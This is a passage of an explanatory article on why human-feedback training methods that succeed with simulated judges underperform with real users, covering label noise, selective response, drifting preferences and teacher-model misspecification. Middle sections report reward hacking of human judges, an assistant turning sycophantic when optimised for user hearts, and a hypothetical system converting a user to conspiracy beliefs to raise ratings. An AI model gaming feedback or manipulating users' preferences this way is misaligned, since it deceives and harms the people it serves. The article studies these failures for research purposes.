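# Why human-feedback methods that work in simulated user studies disappoint in deployment

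## How systems learn from human feedback, and the stages at which they are tested

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks such as a backflip where nobody can write down a formula that scores performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. They watched pairs of video clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and picked the clip they liked better. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat the flip.

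Chat assistants are trained in much the same way. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025; latest version November 2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and it mostly shapes style and other preferences that are too subtle to specify.

Much of the research behind these methods involves few people. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a survey of 45 studies of learning from preferences, published from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half of the studies tested their method on anyone besides their authors. A method can therefore seem finished before anyone else has used it, and some methods that do well with simulated judges later disappoint their intended users.

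### The feedback loop

Reward learning is the general name for inferring a score for behaviour from human input and then training a system to raise that score. Its central part is the reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would judge a behaviour or an answer. In the Hopper experiment the process ran as a cycle:

1. The robot acts, at first at random, and the program stores what it did. In the robotics experiments a quarter of all comparisons came from this early flailing.
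2. The program picks a pair of clips to ask about. There are far more pairs than anyone could watch, so Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models side by side on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the three disagreed most. (They call this crude, and on some tasks it actually hurt.)
3. A person answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The record of that choice is a preference label. A tie counts half for each clip, and the program throws a "can't tell" away.
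4. The program adjusts the reward models so that chosen clips score higher than rejected ones.
5. The robot practises by trial and error, which is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the predicted score stands in for a true one.
6. Practice produces new behaviour, which raises new questions, and the cycle starts over.

The reward model saves human time. Systems of this kind need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is more than people can score. With a reward model, people judged less than 1% of what the system did.

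It matters that people give feedback repeatedly during training. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. People had not yet seen this behavior when they gave their feedback, so they could not have marked it as bad.

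For a chat assistant, people compare two answers to the same request instead of two clips, and the cycle is usually slower and runs in rounds. Lambert recounts that Meta gathered the preference labels for Llama 2, a 2023 language model, in 14 rounds.

### Turning choices into scores

Step 4 needs a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

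P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(rA − rB)))

P is the probability that the judge picks behaviour A over behaviour B. The scores of the two behaviours are rA and rB. A video clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The constant b sets how reliably the judge follows the scores.

Suppose clip A scores 3, clip B scores 1, and b is 1. The gap is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and P is 1/1.135, or about 0.88, so the judge should pick A about 88 times in 100. Halving b lowers P to 0.73. At b = 0 the judge chooses at random, and as b grows, the probability of picking the higher-scoring clip approaches 1. With b = 1, scores of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, because only the gap between the scores matters.

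Fitting infers the scores from the choices people made. Each label adds a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model had given to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.13 if the person picks A and 2.13 if they pick B. The program adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty, so surprising answers affect the scores much more than expected ones.

If the gap between two clips were 10 points, a single accidental wrong answer would add a penalty of about 10, and fitting that answer would distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show, which reduces the penalty to about 3.

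When researchers fit a reward model, they usually leave b out, which is the same as setting it to 1. This loses nothing, because doubling b and halving every score gives the same probabilities. When they simulate a judge, they have to choose b, and their choice determines how erratic the judge is. In both uses, the formula describes a judge who has one fixed score for each item and makes mistakes mostly on close calls. It has no term for changes in the judge's standard over the course of the work.

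### Who sits in the judge's chair

The loop runs the same way whoever answers at step 3, so researchers can swap the judge and leave everything else alone. The usual candidates are these, roughly in order of how close they come to real use:

| Stage | Who judges | Whose goal | How long | Pay | Is a true answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted teacher | A program that computes answers from a known reward function | The benchmark designer's | An instant per label | None | Yes, exactly |
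| LLM-simulated user | A large language model (LLM) told to act as a user | One that researchers wrote into its instructions | One conversation at a time | Under a cent per judgement | Sometimes, where a rule checks the outcome |
| User study | Recruited people | One that researchers assign | Minutes to a few hours | A fee, or nothing for volunteers | Often, since many tasks are benchmarks |
| Paid annotators | Crowdworkers or contractors | The buyer's, set out in guidelines | Weeks, in batches | About $1 to over $10 per label | Rarely |
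| Deployment | People using the system for their own purposes | Their own | As long as they keep coming back | None | No |

The prices per judgement are Lambert's, for 2026.

The simplest scripted teacher adds up the true reward of each clip and chooses the clip with the larger total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, thought this too idealized and added some human failings. Their teacher can be noisy (a finite b), give the wrong answer one time in ten, declare a tie when the totals are close, or skip a question when both clips are poor. It can also be short-sighted, giving each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a step ten before the end carries about a third of the weight of the last. Lee and colleagues switched these failings on one at a time to see the effect of each, and they acknowledge that a teacher with only one of them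 may not look much like a real person.

The "true" answer in the last column of the table is true only by the benchmark's own scoring. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a small study in which five volunteers compared clips of a robot, with each clip's official score displayed above it. In one kind of comparison, most of them chose the clip with the lower score, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy or roundabout. Christiano and colleagues dealt with a related problem in advance by removing the penalty for large torques from their robots' official rewards, because a person watching a video cannot see torques.

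LLM-simulated users write the user's side of the conversation and rate the system afterwards (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). On τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service assistants, a script gives the simulated user a goal, such as returning an order or changing a flight, and a rule then checks whether the company's database ended up in the right state. Other simulators are based on real people. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, extracted from each recorded work session a profile of what the user wanted, what constraints they set, how they wrote and when they would have stopped. A language model then played that user with a different assistant for up to 30 turns.

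User studies involve real people, but the participants still pursue goals assigned to them. In the τ-bench comparison, 451 participants from the recruitment site Prolific acted out the same customer scripts, one of which involved booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Participants' patience also limits what researchers can ask of them. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data* tested its method with 16 people, with budgets of 40 and 48 labels, on two tasks chosen because so few labels would be enough. The tasks tested in user studies may therefore be the ones that suit human participants.

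Annotators work at a larger scale, and mostly on requests that are not their own. Lambert says a typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and that even a small one costs around $500,000. Annotation can overlap with user studies. The 2017 contractors were paid annotators, but they labelled benchmark tasks whose true reward the researchers knew and had hidden from the system.

In deployment, nobody asks the user a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta's chat assistant, where users can hold a finger on a reply to attach a heart. About 0.1% of replies get one. At that rate, collecting the 700 labels that sufficed for a simulated robot would take about 700,000 replies. The training data record every other reply as "no heart", whether the user disliked the answer, was satisfied and left, or had never discovered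 the feature. Deployment does allow A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of real users different versions of the system. Han and colleagues could compare three versions on at least a million requests each.

### Why researchers simulate, and what they leave out

The obvious reason to simulate human feedback is to save money, though the sums were small in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one run on an Atari video game took about $25 of computing and, for 5,000 labels, about $36 of human time at the US minimum wage. The expense matters more when researchers repeat experiments. On their eight robotics tasks, they ran the scripted teacher five times each with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels, for a total of 98,000 labels. At the contractors' pace of three to five seconds per answer, people would have needed roughly 80 to 140 hours. The researchers ran the human condition once per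 task, and an author labelled two of the eight tasks because time was short.

Studies commonly compare a single run with human feedback to an average of five runs with scripted feedback. Learning curves vary from run to run, so this comparison is weak evidence whichever performs better.

Simulated users also make studies easier to repeat. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) stresses that researchers can control a simulated user, and so reproduce an experiment or change one thing at a time. A real person changes over an hour of judging robot clips. The case for simulation is even stronger for assistants that hold long conversations, because each new version of the assistant replies differently and needs a fresh user to react to it. In their study of replayed work sessions, Zhou and colleagues give this as the practical reason simulators are now used in both testing and training.

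The hardest advantage to replace is the known reward. Lee and colleagues can divide the true score of a system that learned from labels by the true score of one trained on the real reward, and report that the method achieved, say, 80% of that score. With an actual human goal, researchers have no such score to divide by. They can watch the backflip and judge whether it looks right, which is roughly what Christiano and colleagues did.

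None of this is controversial, and the best-known critics of simulated feedback accept it. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, say that synthetic feedback should be a core part of any evaluation. Their complaint is about stopping there. They list what it can miss:

- fatigue
- distraction
- inconsistency between labellers
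- delay in labelling
- prior exposure to the task
- the relative difficulty of different forms of feedback

Elsewhere in the paper they add misunderstanding of the task, motivation and expertise.

Some of these factors have already affected experiments. In the 2017 experiments, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, which made Hopper's progress on its standard task irregular. Researchers were worried enough about prior exposure that they told the Atari contractors to play each game for five minutes before judging it. The difficulty of the question is the subtlest factor. Researchers who use scripted teachers compare methods by the number of labels each needs, and a script answers a hard question as fast as an easy one. A method that halved the number of questions by asking only very hard ones would look better in that comparison, even though it might well take more human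 time.

A programmer could add most of the list to a scripted teacher. *B-Pref* already includes slips and short-sightedness, and lowering b over the course of a session would crudely model fatigue. But the rate of decline would have to be measured in people, and Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in this kind of labelling when they wrote. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that simulated judges save time early on, but that results with them can differ from results with people, and that researchers still need to find out which features of human feedback cause the difference.

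### Three ways to disappoint

"Works worse with real people" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

The system may learn more slowly because human labels are noisier or arrive late, so it needs more of them to reach the same score. This is a minor problem when labels are easy to get, but it makes the method fail when only 48 are available. Collecting more labels or asking better questions fixes it, and testing with a scripted teacher that has realistic noise can reveal the problem in advance.

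A system can also learn the wrong thing when the labels err in a consistent direction, because the reward model learns the error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites an early case in which labellers working from flat video could not judge depth, so the learned reward did not capture the behaviour they wanted. Collecting more labels from the same video would only reinforce the error. Training then makes matters worse, because a system that raises its score by trial and error tends to find whatever the judges overlook. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. RLHF was partly an attempt to avoid the reward hacking common with hand-written rewards, but the survey notes that a system may learn to exploit errors in human judgement instead.

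Finally, a system may learn exactly what the feedback rewards and still leave its users worse off. People may reward an answer that pleases them over one that is accurate or in their interest, and a system that learns this preference well becomes sycophantic. Users of Meta's assistant often sent hearts when a conversation was ending warmly. When Han and colleagues optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began signing off with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". Their reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals of unsafe requests, since users seldom send a heart to a refusal. Better labelling would not have helped, because the reward model was right about how users behave. The mistake was to treat a heart as a measure of what is good for the person who sends it.

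A scripted teacher cannot reveal this last kind of failure, no matter how many human flaws its designers add. They use the same reward function to generate the teacher's labels and to score the trained system, so a system that learns to satisfy that function scores well by construction.

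## What theory predicts when the model of the teacher is wrong

Every reward-learning method relies on a model of its teacher, an assumption about how people's judgements follow from what they want. The usual model is the Bradley-Terry formula. No such model is exactly right, and the harm a wrong model causes depends less on how many mistakes people make than on whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

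### Mistakes without a pattern

Suppose that a label comes out wrong with probability e, and that e is the same whatever the person is judging. Someone who prefers answer A with probability p then produces an "A" label in two ways. Either they prefer A and the label is right, or they prefer B and the label is wrong. Adding the two gives

observed share of A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If each label is flipped at random with probability e = 0.3, a true preference of 70% appears as 58%. The observed share moves towards 50% but doesn't cross it as long as e is below 0.5, so with enough labels the majority will still favour the option people actually prefer.

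Random label flips increase the number of labels needed to detect a preference. In the example, A's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 8, a factor of 1 − 2e = 0.4. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes about 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels. At e = 0.1, it takes about 1.6 times as many. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves both results for yes-or-no labels in general and traces them to 1988 work by Angluin and Laird. For language models that learn directly from preference labels, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives a matching bound, in which random flips multiply the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2e).

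Random flips preserve the order of two answers but distort the estimated gap between their scores, and collecting more labels does not fix this. The distortion arises because flips change the odds from which the Bradley-Terry formula infers scores. When 10% of labels are flipped (e = 0.1), a true gap of 5 points is estimated as 2.1, and a true gap of 2 as 1.4. This can reverse a decision that depends on averages. If a new writing style improves a third of an assistant's answers by 5 points and worsens the rest by 2, it gains 0.33 points per answer on average, but the flipped data show a loss of 0.23. A system trained to raise its average score would reject the style, even though the estimated gap for each pair still favors the better answer.

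Anyone who knows e can correct for this when fitting the scores. Chowdhury and colleagues do so, and their corrected method held up better than the standard one when they added flips to film-review and chat data. Christiano and colleagues made a similar correction in 2017 by assuming that 10% of answers were random. But according to *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no method can undo flips on close calls. These flips look like ordinary differences of taste, so they don't stand out from the rest of the data the way wrong labels on clear-cut cases do.

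Diochnos also considers an opponent who corrupts the data on purpose. If the opponent gets a random fraction of the cases and can only flip their labels, learning is no harder than with random flips, provided that a perfect rule exists and the learner can represent it. If the opponent can also replace the cases themselves, a corruption rate of about 4.8% prevents any learner from guaranteeing an error below 5%, however much data it collects. Users decide when to respond, so they also control which cases reach the data, even though they are not opponents.

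### Who responds

Selective response means that feedback comes from only some users or situations, and that those who respond do not represent the rest. As an invented example, suppose answers A and B each go to 1,000 users. Dissatisfied users rate either answer 10% of the time, but satisfied users rate A 2% of the time and B 6% of the time.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
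| Thumbs-up | 14 | 36 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 400 |
| Thumbs-down | 30 | 40 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of ratings | 32% | 47% |

The worse answer wins, and a million more ratings would only make its lead look more certain.

The order reverses because satisfied users rate B more often than A. Dissatisfied users also rate more often than satisfied ones, but that alone would not change the order. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down equals the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users, multiplied by the ratio of their response rates. If the response rates were the same for both answers, both thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratios would change by the same factor and A would stay ahead. For example, if satisfied users rated either answer 2% of the time, A would score 32% and B 23%. The difference need not be large, since B overtakes A once its satisfied users rate more than about 3.1% of the time.

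A clarifying question may be the best reply to a vague request, but *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often skip the thumbs-up on such replies and save it for the final answer. Implicit feedback, which is inferred from behaviour such as copying an answer, has the same problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that people copy good answers to factual questions into their documents, but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A reward model that treated "not copied" as "disliked" would therefore undervalue conversation.

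No one can detect the problem from the ratings alone. Answer A's 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down could come from 700 satisfied users who rate 2% of the time, or from 350 who rate 4% of the time if the other 650 users rate about 4.6% of the time. To show how much this ambiguity can matter, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, took a public dataset of answers scored by the language model GPT-4, treated the scores as the truth, and simulated users who rate selectively. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, depending on how unequal they made the response rates. Statistical corrections without outside knowledge of those rates still missed by 22 to 33 points. With even rough knowledge of the rates, the error fell to 4 to 13 points.

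### When the user changes

Another pattern is intent drift, a change over time in what a user wants or in the standard by which they judge. For example, a user might have chosen A over B 80% of the time last year but choose it only 30% of the time now. If half the labels come from each period, the pooled data show a 55% preference for A, so the system keeps serving A to someone who now mostly wants B. B would come out ahead only if recent labels made up more than 60% of the data.

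One remedy for changing preferences is to give old labels less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) tested this on artificial preferences that shifted over 100 time steps, and its method predicted current preferences better than one that weighted all labels equally. But averaging out random errors requires collecting and keeping many labels. Discarding old labels too quickly leaves too few for this, while keeping them too long results in learning an outdated preference.

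It also requires knowing that the user has changed. A pooled figure of 55% could equally come from two groups with steady but opposite tastes, in which case discarding old labels would gain nothing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, reports a proof that choices between two answers cannot identify such a mixture when the data don't record which group made each choice. Identifying it then requires rankings of three or more answers.

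### Preferences that the system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, question the assumption in the drift example that the current preference should count. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. A method that discounts old labels follows the later request, even though Alice anticipated it when she gave the first instruction.

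The problem is worse when the system can change what people want. Carroll and colleagues extend the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this case. Instead of scoring every action with one fixed reward function, their version lets the score also depend on the person's state of mind, including their beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can alter.

In their simplest case, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who has no interest in them, or leave him alone. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. Over three steps the total is +100, against zero for leaving him alone. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. This happens even though every rating is honest and the reward model could predict each one perfectly.

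Planning less far ahead would spare Bob, but it creates another problem. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes trust later, so a short-sighted recommender learns to show it, while a far-sighted one learns to avoid it.

Learning a person's preferences once and holding them fixed doesn't help either. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the best policy according to those preferences is to keep him a believer, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues compare this to a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a client who endorses his own unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot would encourage those habits even if the client was about to question them.

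"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" examines eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count, including that of the person's present self, their final self and the self that would have developed without the system. All eight either reward unwanted influence in some case or are so cautious that the system may do nothing. The most cautious one permits only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction, so in Bob's case the system can only leave him alone.

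Carroll and colleagues present these toy examples as proof that such failures can exist. The examples also assume that the system's designers know exactly how people's preferences respond to its actions, which nobody does. The argument holds without that assumption, since knowing less would hardly make it easier to choose between the two Alices. It also identifies a limit of simulation, where the usual scripted teacher has a fixed reward function. A system trained on that teacher can never discover that changing the teacher could increase its reward.

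### How far a small error can spread

Each example so far has had its own flaw. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study the more general question of whether a nearly correct model of people yields a nearly correct reward. They focus on demonstrations, where a learner watches what a person does, assumes the person acts more or less sensibly, and infers the goal.

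Their first, discouraging result is that when actions vary continuously, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose real goal is far from the one the learner infers. In their example, an action is a number from 0 to 1, and the goal determines whether low or high numbers are better. The learner sees a single action, 1, and concludes that the person wants high numbers. The person actually wants low numbers but greatly overvalues a very narrow range of actions around 1. The range is so narrow that this error barely affects their overall behaviour, but the one recorded action happens to fall inside it.

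Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded data. Their second result excludes cases like this and gives a reassuring bound:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × (difference between assumed and actual behaviour)

The constant c measures how sharply people's behaviour depends on their goal. The bound holds if, roughly, an action that loses appeal as the goal shifts in one direction does not regain it as the goal shifts further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation puzzle that violates this natural-sounding condition.

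Hong and colleagues then tested the idea on simulated people with known biases, such as overvaluing nearby rewards, and on ten real players of Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players, colleagues from the researchers' own university, tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching pads that were off to one side. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled play, then moved the learner's model of the players step by step from ideal play towards that program. The closer the model came to the program, the better the learner inferred where the pad was. This is good evidence that ordinary human clumsiness need not be catastrophic. But the learner had to infer only a single number, the pad's position, and merging ten players into one program removes the differences between them.

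Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can produce very large errors in the reward. They measure error with a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all behaviours identically. They reject the numerical distance that Hong and colleagues use because it doesn't reliably reflect these rankings. Doubling every score changes a reward function's values a lot without changing which behaviour is best, and two functions with tiny scores of opposite sign are numerically close but rank behaviours in opposite orders.

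Both papers study demonstrations, so applying their results to ratings takes some care. Still, the thumbs example supports the pessimists without relying on a contrived quirk. A designer could correct for selective response but wrongly assume that B's satisfied users rate 2% of the time, as A's do. The designer would be wrong about the behaviour of only 24 users in 1,000, yet would conclude that B satisfies 82% of its users and rank it above A. The bound of Hong and colleagues does not rule this out. When most people stay silent whatever they think, behaviour hardly depends on satisfaction, so c is tiny, and the bound allows a large error because it divides by c.

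### Why not build a better model of people?

*Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) argues that researchers should model the people who give feedback more realistically. The title refers to the general form of the Bradley-Terry assumption, that people pick the best option apart from random slips. Lindner and El-Assady object that real feedback is personal, contextual and dynamic. A conscientious person may grade more strictly than a careless one, and a novice may be able to judge a task that they could not demonstrate. Lindner (2023), in a summary for general readers, adds that a doctor may scrutinise an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using an assistant on a phone. Feedback also changes over time because people learn as they give it.

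This is a position paper that poses 18 research questions and reports no data. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) later supported at least part of it with an experiment in which telling people different things about a system's abilities changed which behaviours they preferred. If people approve of a risky route because they think the robot can handle it, their label reflects a belief about the robot as well as a preference.

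Lindner and El-Assady consider the flawed simulated teachers in *B-Pref* a step in the right direction, but point out that the flaws are based on neither research on cognitive bias nor human data. A method that copes with these flaws may therefore still fail on the mistakes people make.

Building more realistic models of the teacher is hard for two reasons. Researchers use simple models largely because they make learning tractable, as Lindner and El-Assady concede. A system also cannot learn both people's biases and their goals from their behavior alone. A player who keeps missing the landing pad may be bad at the game or may want to land elsewhere, and the recorded flights fit both explanations. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate the two using a single set of data. Separating them requires outside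 information, such as the player's answer when asked where they meant to land.

### Misleading scores in simulation

Even with a perfect model of the teacher, researchers can misjudge what a system has learned. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, examine the two most common kinds of score in simulated studies of robots. One compares the learned reward function with the true one. The other measures the true reward the robot collects when it acts on what it learned.

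In their example, a robot drives to a target along a smooth curve. The user dislikes long paths and jerky ones equally, so the true weights on length and jerkiness are both 0.5. Two learners get these weights slightly wrong, in opposite directions. Both score 0.98 out of 1 on alignment, a standard measure of how nearly two sets of weights point the same way. The last two columns show the total penalty, under the user's true weights, for the path that each set of weights produces.

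| Weights (length, jerkiness) | Alignment | Penalty, first target | Penalty, second target |
|---|---|---|---|
| User: 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 5.84 | 3.39 |
| Learner A: 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 5.92 | 3.56 |
| Learner B: 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 6.36 | 3.39 |

For the first target, A's path is nearly ideal and B's is clearly worse. Alignment does not reflect this difference at all, but a researcher who measured the reward collected would notice it and pick A. When the target moves, however, B drives the ideal path and A does not.

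This happens because behaviour does not change smoothly with the weights. A robot that passes an obstacle on the left may keep doing so over a wide range of weights, then switch to the right after a small further change. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that there is no limit to how badly either score can mislead. The loss of reward can be arbitrarily large however close alignment is to 1, unless it is exactly 1, and a near-perfect result in one setting guarantees nothing about the result in another.

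To see whether this happens outside constructed examples, Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew random weights for simulations of a mobile robot, a car and an arm that serves drinks. The average correlation between alignment and collected reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. The average correlation between the rewards collected in two different settings was 0.44 for the robot, 0.48 for the car and 0.80 for the arm. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for good methods, because the "learned" weights were random draws and many were far from the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora did not check how many published results the problem affects. But the finding weakens the main advantage of simulation, the known reward, because a result such as 80% of the best possible score applies only to the settings in which it was measured.

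### What the mathematics cannot supply

Theory does not establish how large any of these errors are in practice, because the theorems describe worst cases or give bounds with constants that nobody has measured in users. Simulations also need error rates, which researchers choose. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their proofs, and Morandi and Viswanathan try response biases from 1:1 to 30:1. In one test in *PEARL* (2026), a study of learning under shifting preferences, 75% of simulated users reverse their tastes over three rounds of training and then never change again, on the grounds that endless drift would be unrealistic. That may be so, but a method tuned to these simulated users could fail with people whose preferences keep changing.

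In the thumbs example, the ranking depends on whether B's satisfied users rate more or less than 3.1% of the time. To find out, someone would have to learn how many of the users who left no rating were satisfied, for instance by surveying a random sample of them.

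## Scripted teachers compared with human labellers on the same tasks

The most direct way to find out whether a scripted teacher can stand in for people is to have both label the same robot's behaviour, train one robot on each set of labels in the same way, and compare the two robots. Few researchers have done this. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* surveyed 45 studies and found that fewer than half had even tested their method on people other than their own authors.

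Calarina Muslimani and Matthew Taylor, who carried out the survey, searched by keyword for work on learning from preferences and followed citations of two popular papers. They counted conference, journal and workshop papers that reported experiments, and left out preprints and anything about large language models. By their rule, 22 studies pass and 23 fail. One paper appears in both lists, so the share that passes is either half or slightly less.

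The rule is also lenient, since one of the studies passed with four participants. Among the 18 studies that report a number, the median is 19 participants. Only 41% of the studies with human participants included any non-experts. A study can also pass without comparing human labellers with scripted teachers. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, complain that earlier tests with people were cursory and covered only the newly proposed method.

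### The 2017 comparison

Christiano and colleagues made an early comparison on eight simulated robotics tasks. The robots learned from 700 human labels or, in separate runs, from 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a script that always picked the clip with the higher official reward. Depending on the task, 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 to 700 scripted ones. On Atari video games, 5,500 human labels often worked about as well as 3,300 scripted ones.

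A modest rate of random labelling errors could produce gaps of this size. By the formula for random label flips, an 11% error rate raises the number of labels needed by a factor of about 1.7, the Atari ratio, and a 15% rate doubles it. Christiano and colleagues suggest more varied causes. Contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven speeds, and their uneven pace concentrated the labels on whatever the system was doing at the time. When trained on human labels, the system never learned to clear the first level of the game Q*bert, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are hard to follow.

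Human labels also gave better results on two tasks. One was the racing game Enduro, where the system that learned from human labels beat one trained on the game's real score. An untrained system driving at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the real score gives it little to learn from, but the labellers tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

The other win was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where human labels did much better than scripted ones. This is weaker evidence for the value of human judgement than it seems, because the contractors were in effect applying a second reward function that the researchers had written in plain English. The instructions told them to prefer the robot that was standing upright, then the one whose centre was higher, and to use speed only to break ties between robots that were both upright or both not. The official reward also had a bonus for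 staying upright, but it was less useful for learning.

### Scripts with human faults

One response to the gap between scripted teachers and human labellers is to build faults into the scripted teacher. Lee and colleagues did this in 2021 with *B-Pref*, and *Residual Reward Models* shows how much two of those faults can impair a robot arm learning to press a button.

The milder teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it errs mostly when the two options are close in value. PEBBLE, a widely used preference method, succeeded 72% of the time with this teacher. The harsher teacher flips a fixed share of its answers, however obvious the right answer is. A method called MRN succeeded 16% of the time when 10% of answers were flipped, and 2% of the time when 15% were flipped. Systems trained on the real reward succeeded at least 99% of the time.

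The two tests used different methods and amounts of training, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the drop to 16% is far worse than the formula for random flips would suggest, because under that formula about 1.6 times as many labels can offset a 10% flip rate. The formula only covers how many labels are needed to detect a preference, and leaves out how a neural network behaves when it is trained on labels that no reward function can explain, on pairs where the better option is obvious.

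Human labels were useful in 2017, although that method did allow for 10% random answers. If people made errors like the harsher teacher's, we would expect their labels to be close to useless. So the kind of error matters as well as the rate, and there are still few measurements of either in people. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulate six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations, with an adjustable amount of noise. They encourage studies with human subjects to determine the right amount.

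### Fifty people for every pair

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple ran the most thorough comparison. They trained simulated two-legged robots to stand, walk or run. Each robot trained for 500,000 steps and received 1,000 preference labels in ten rounds of 100, the last at step 190,000.

In the human condition, 50 people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. The researchers sent out 200 pairs per round so that at least 100 would be usable, and discarded any pair on which the most common answer was "cannot tell". In total, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave roughly 280,000 judgements.

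Each score below is the official reward earned by a robot trained on labels, divided by the official reward earned by a robot trained directly on that reward. A score of 1 means that the two robots did equally well.

| Period | Labels from | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after the first round | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Script | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
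| | Script | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The comparison is fairest in the first round, when people and the script labelled the same clips because the robots had not yet received any information about their tasks. In later rounds the clips differed, because each robot's behaviour depended on the labels it had already received.

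People did better in that first round, and Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to ties. The early clips show a robot flailing, and the crowd often rated two of them equally good. The script never recorded a tie. Two such clips rarely earn exactly the same reward, and the script gives a tiny difference the same full-strength label as a large one, so the reward model has to learn large differences that aren't there.

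The result of a further test fits this explanation. When the researchers trained only on the 100 pairs with the most agreement among the crowd, the scores were 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, well below the 0.66 and 0.87 from a random 100. The pairs with less agreement evidently carried useful information. Running scores differed slightly in the other direction, within the noise. If ties are the whole explanation, the advantage is not unique to human labellers, because a script can also label pairs as ties, as one of the teachers in *B-Pref* does.

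Agreement with the script was a poor guide to how well labels train a robot. In the first round, the crowd's label matched the script's on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and only 58% for running. Yet running was the task on which the two kinds of label produced the most similar robots. Some of the mismatches must be pairs the crowd labelled as ties, since the script never labels a pair a tie.

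### Why people fell behind

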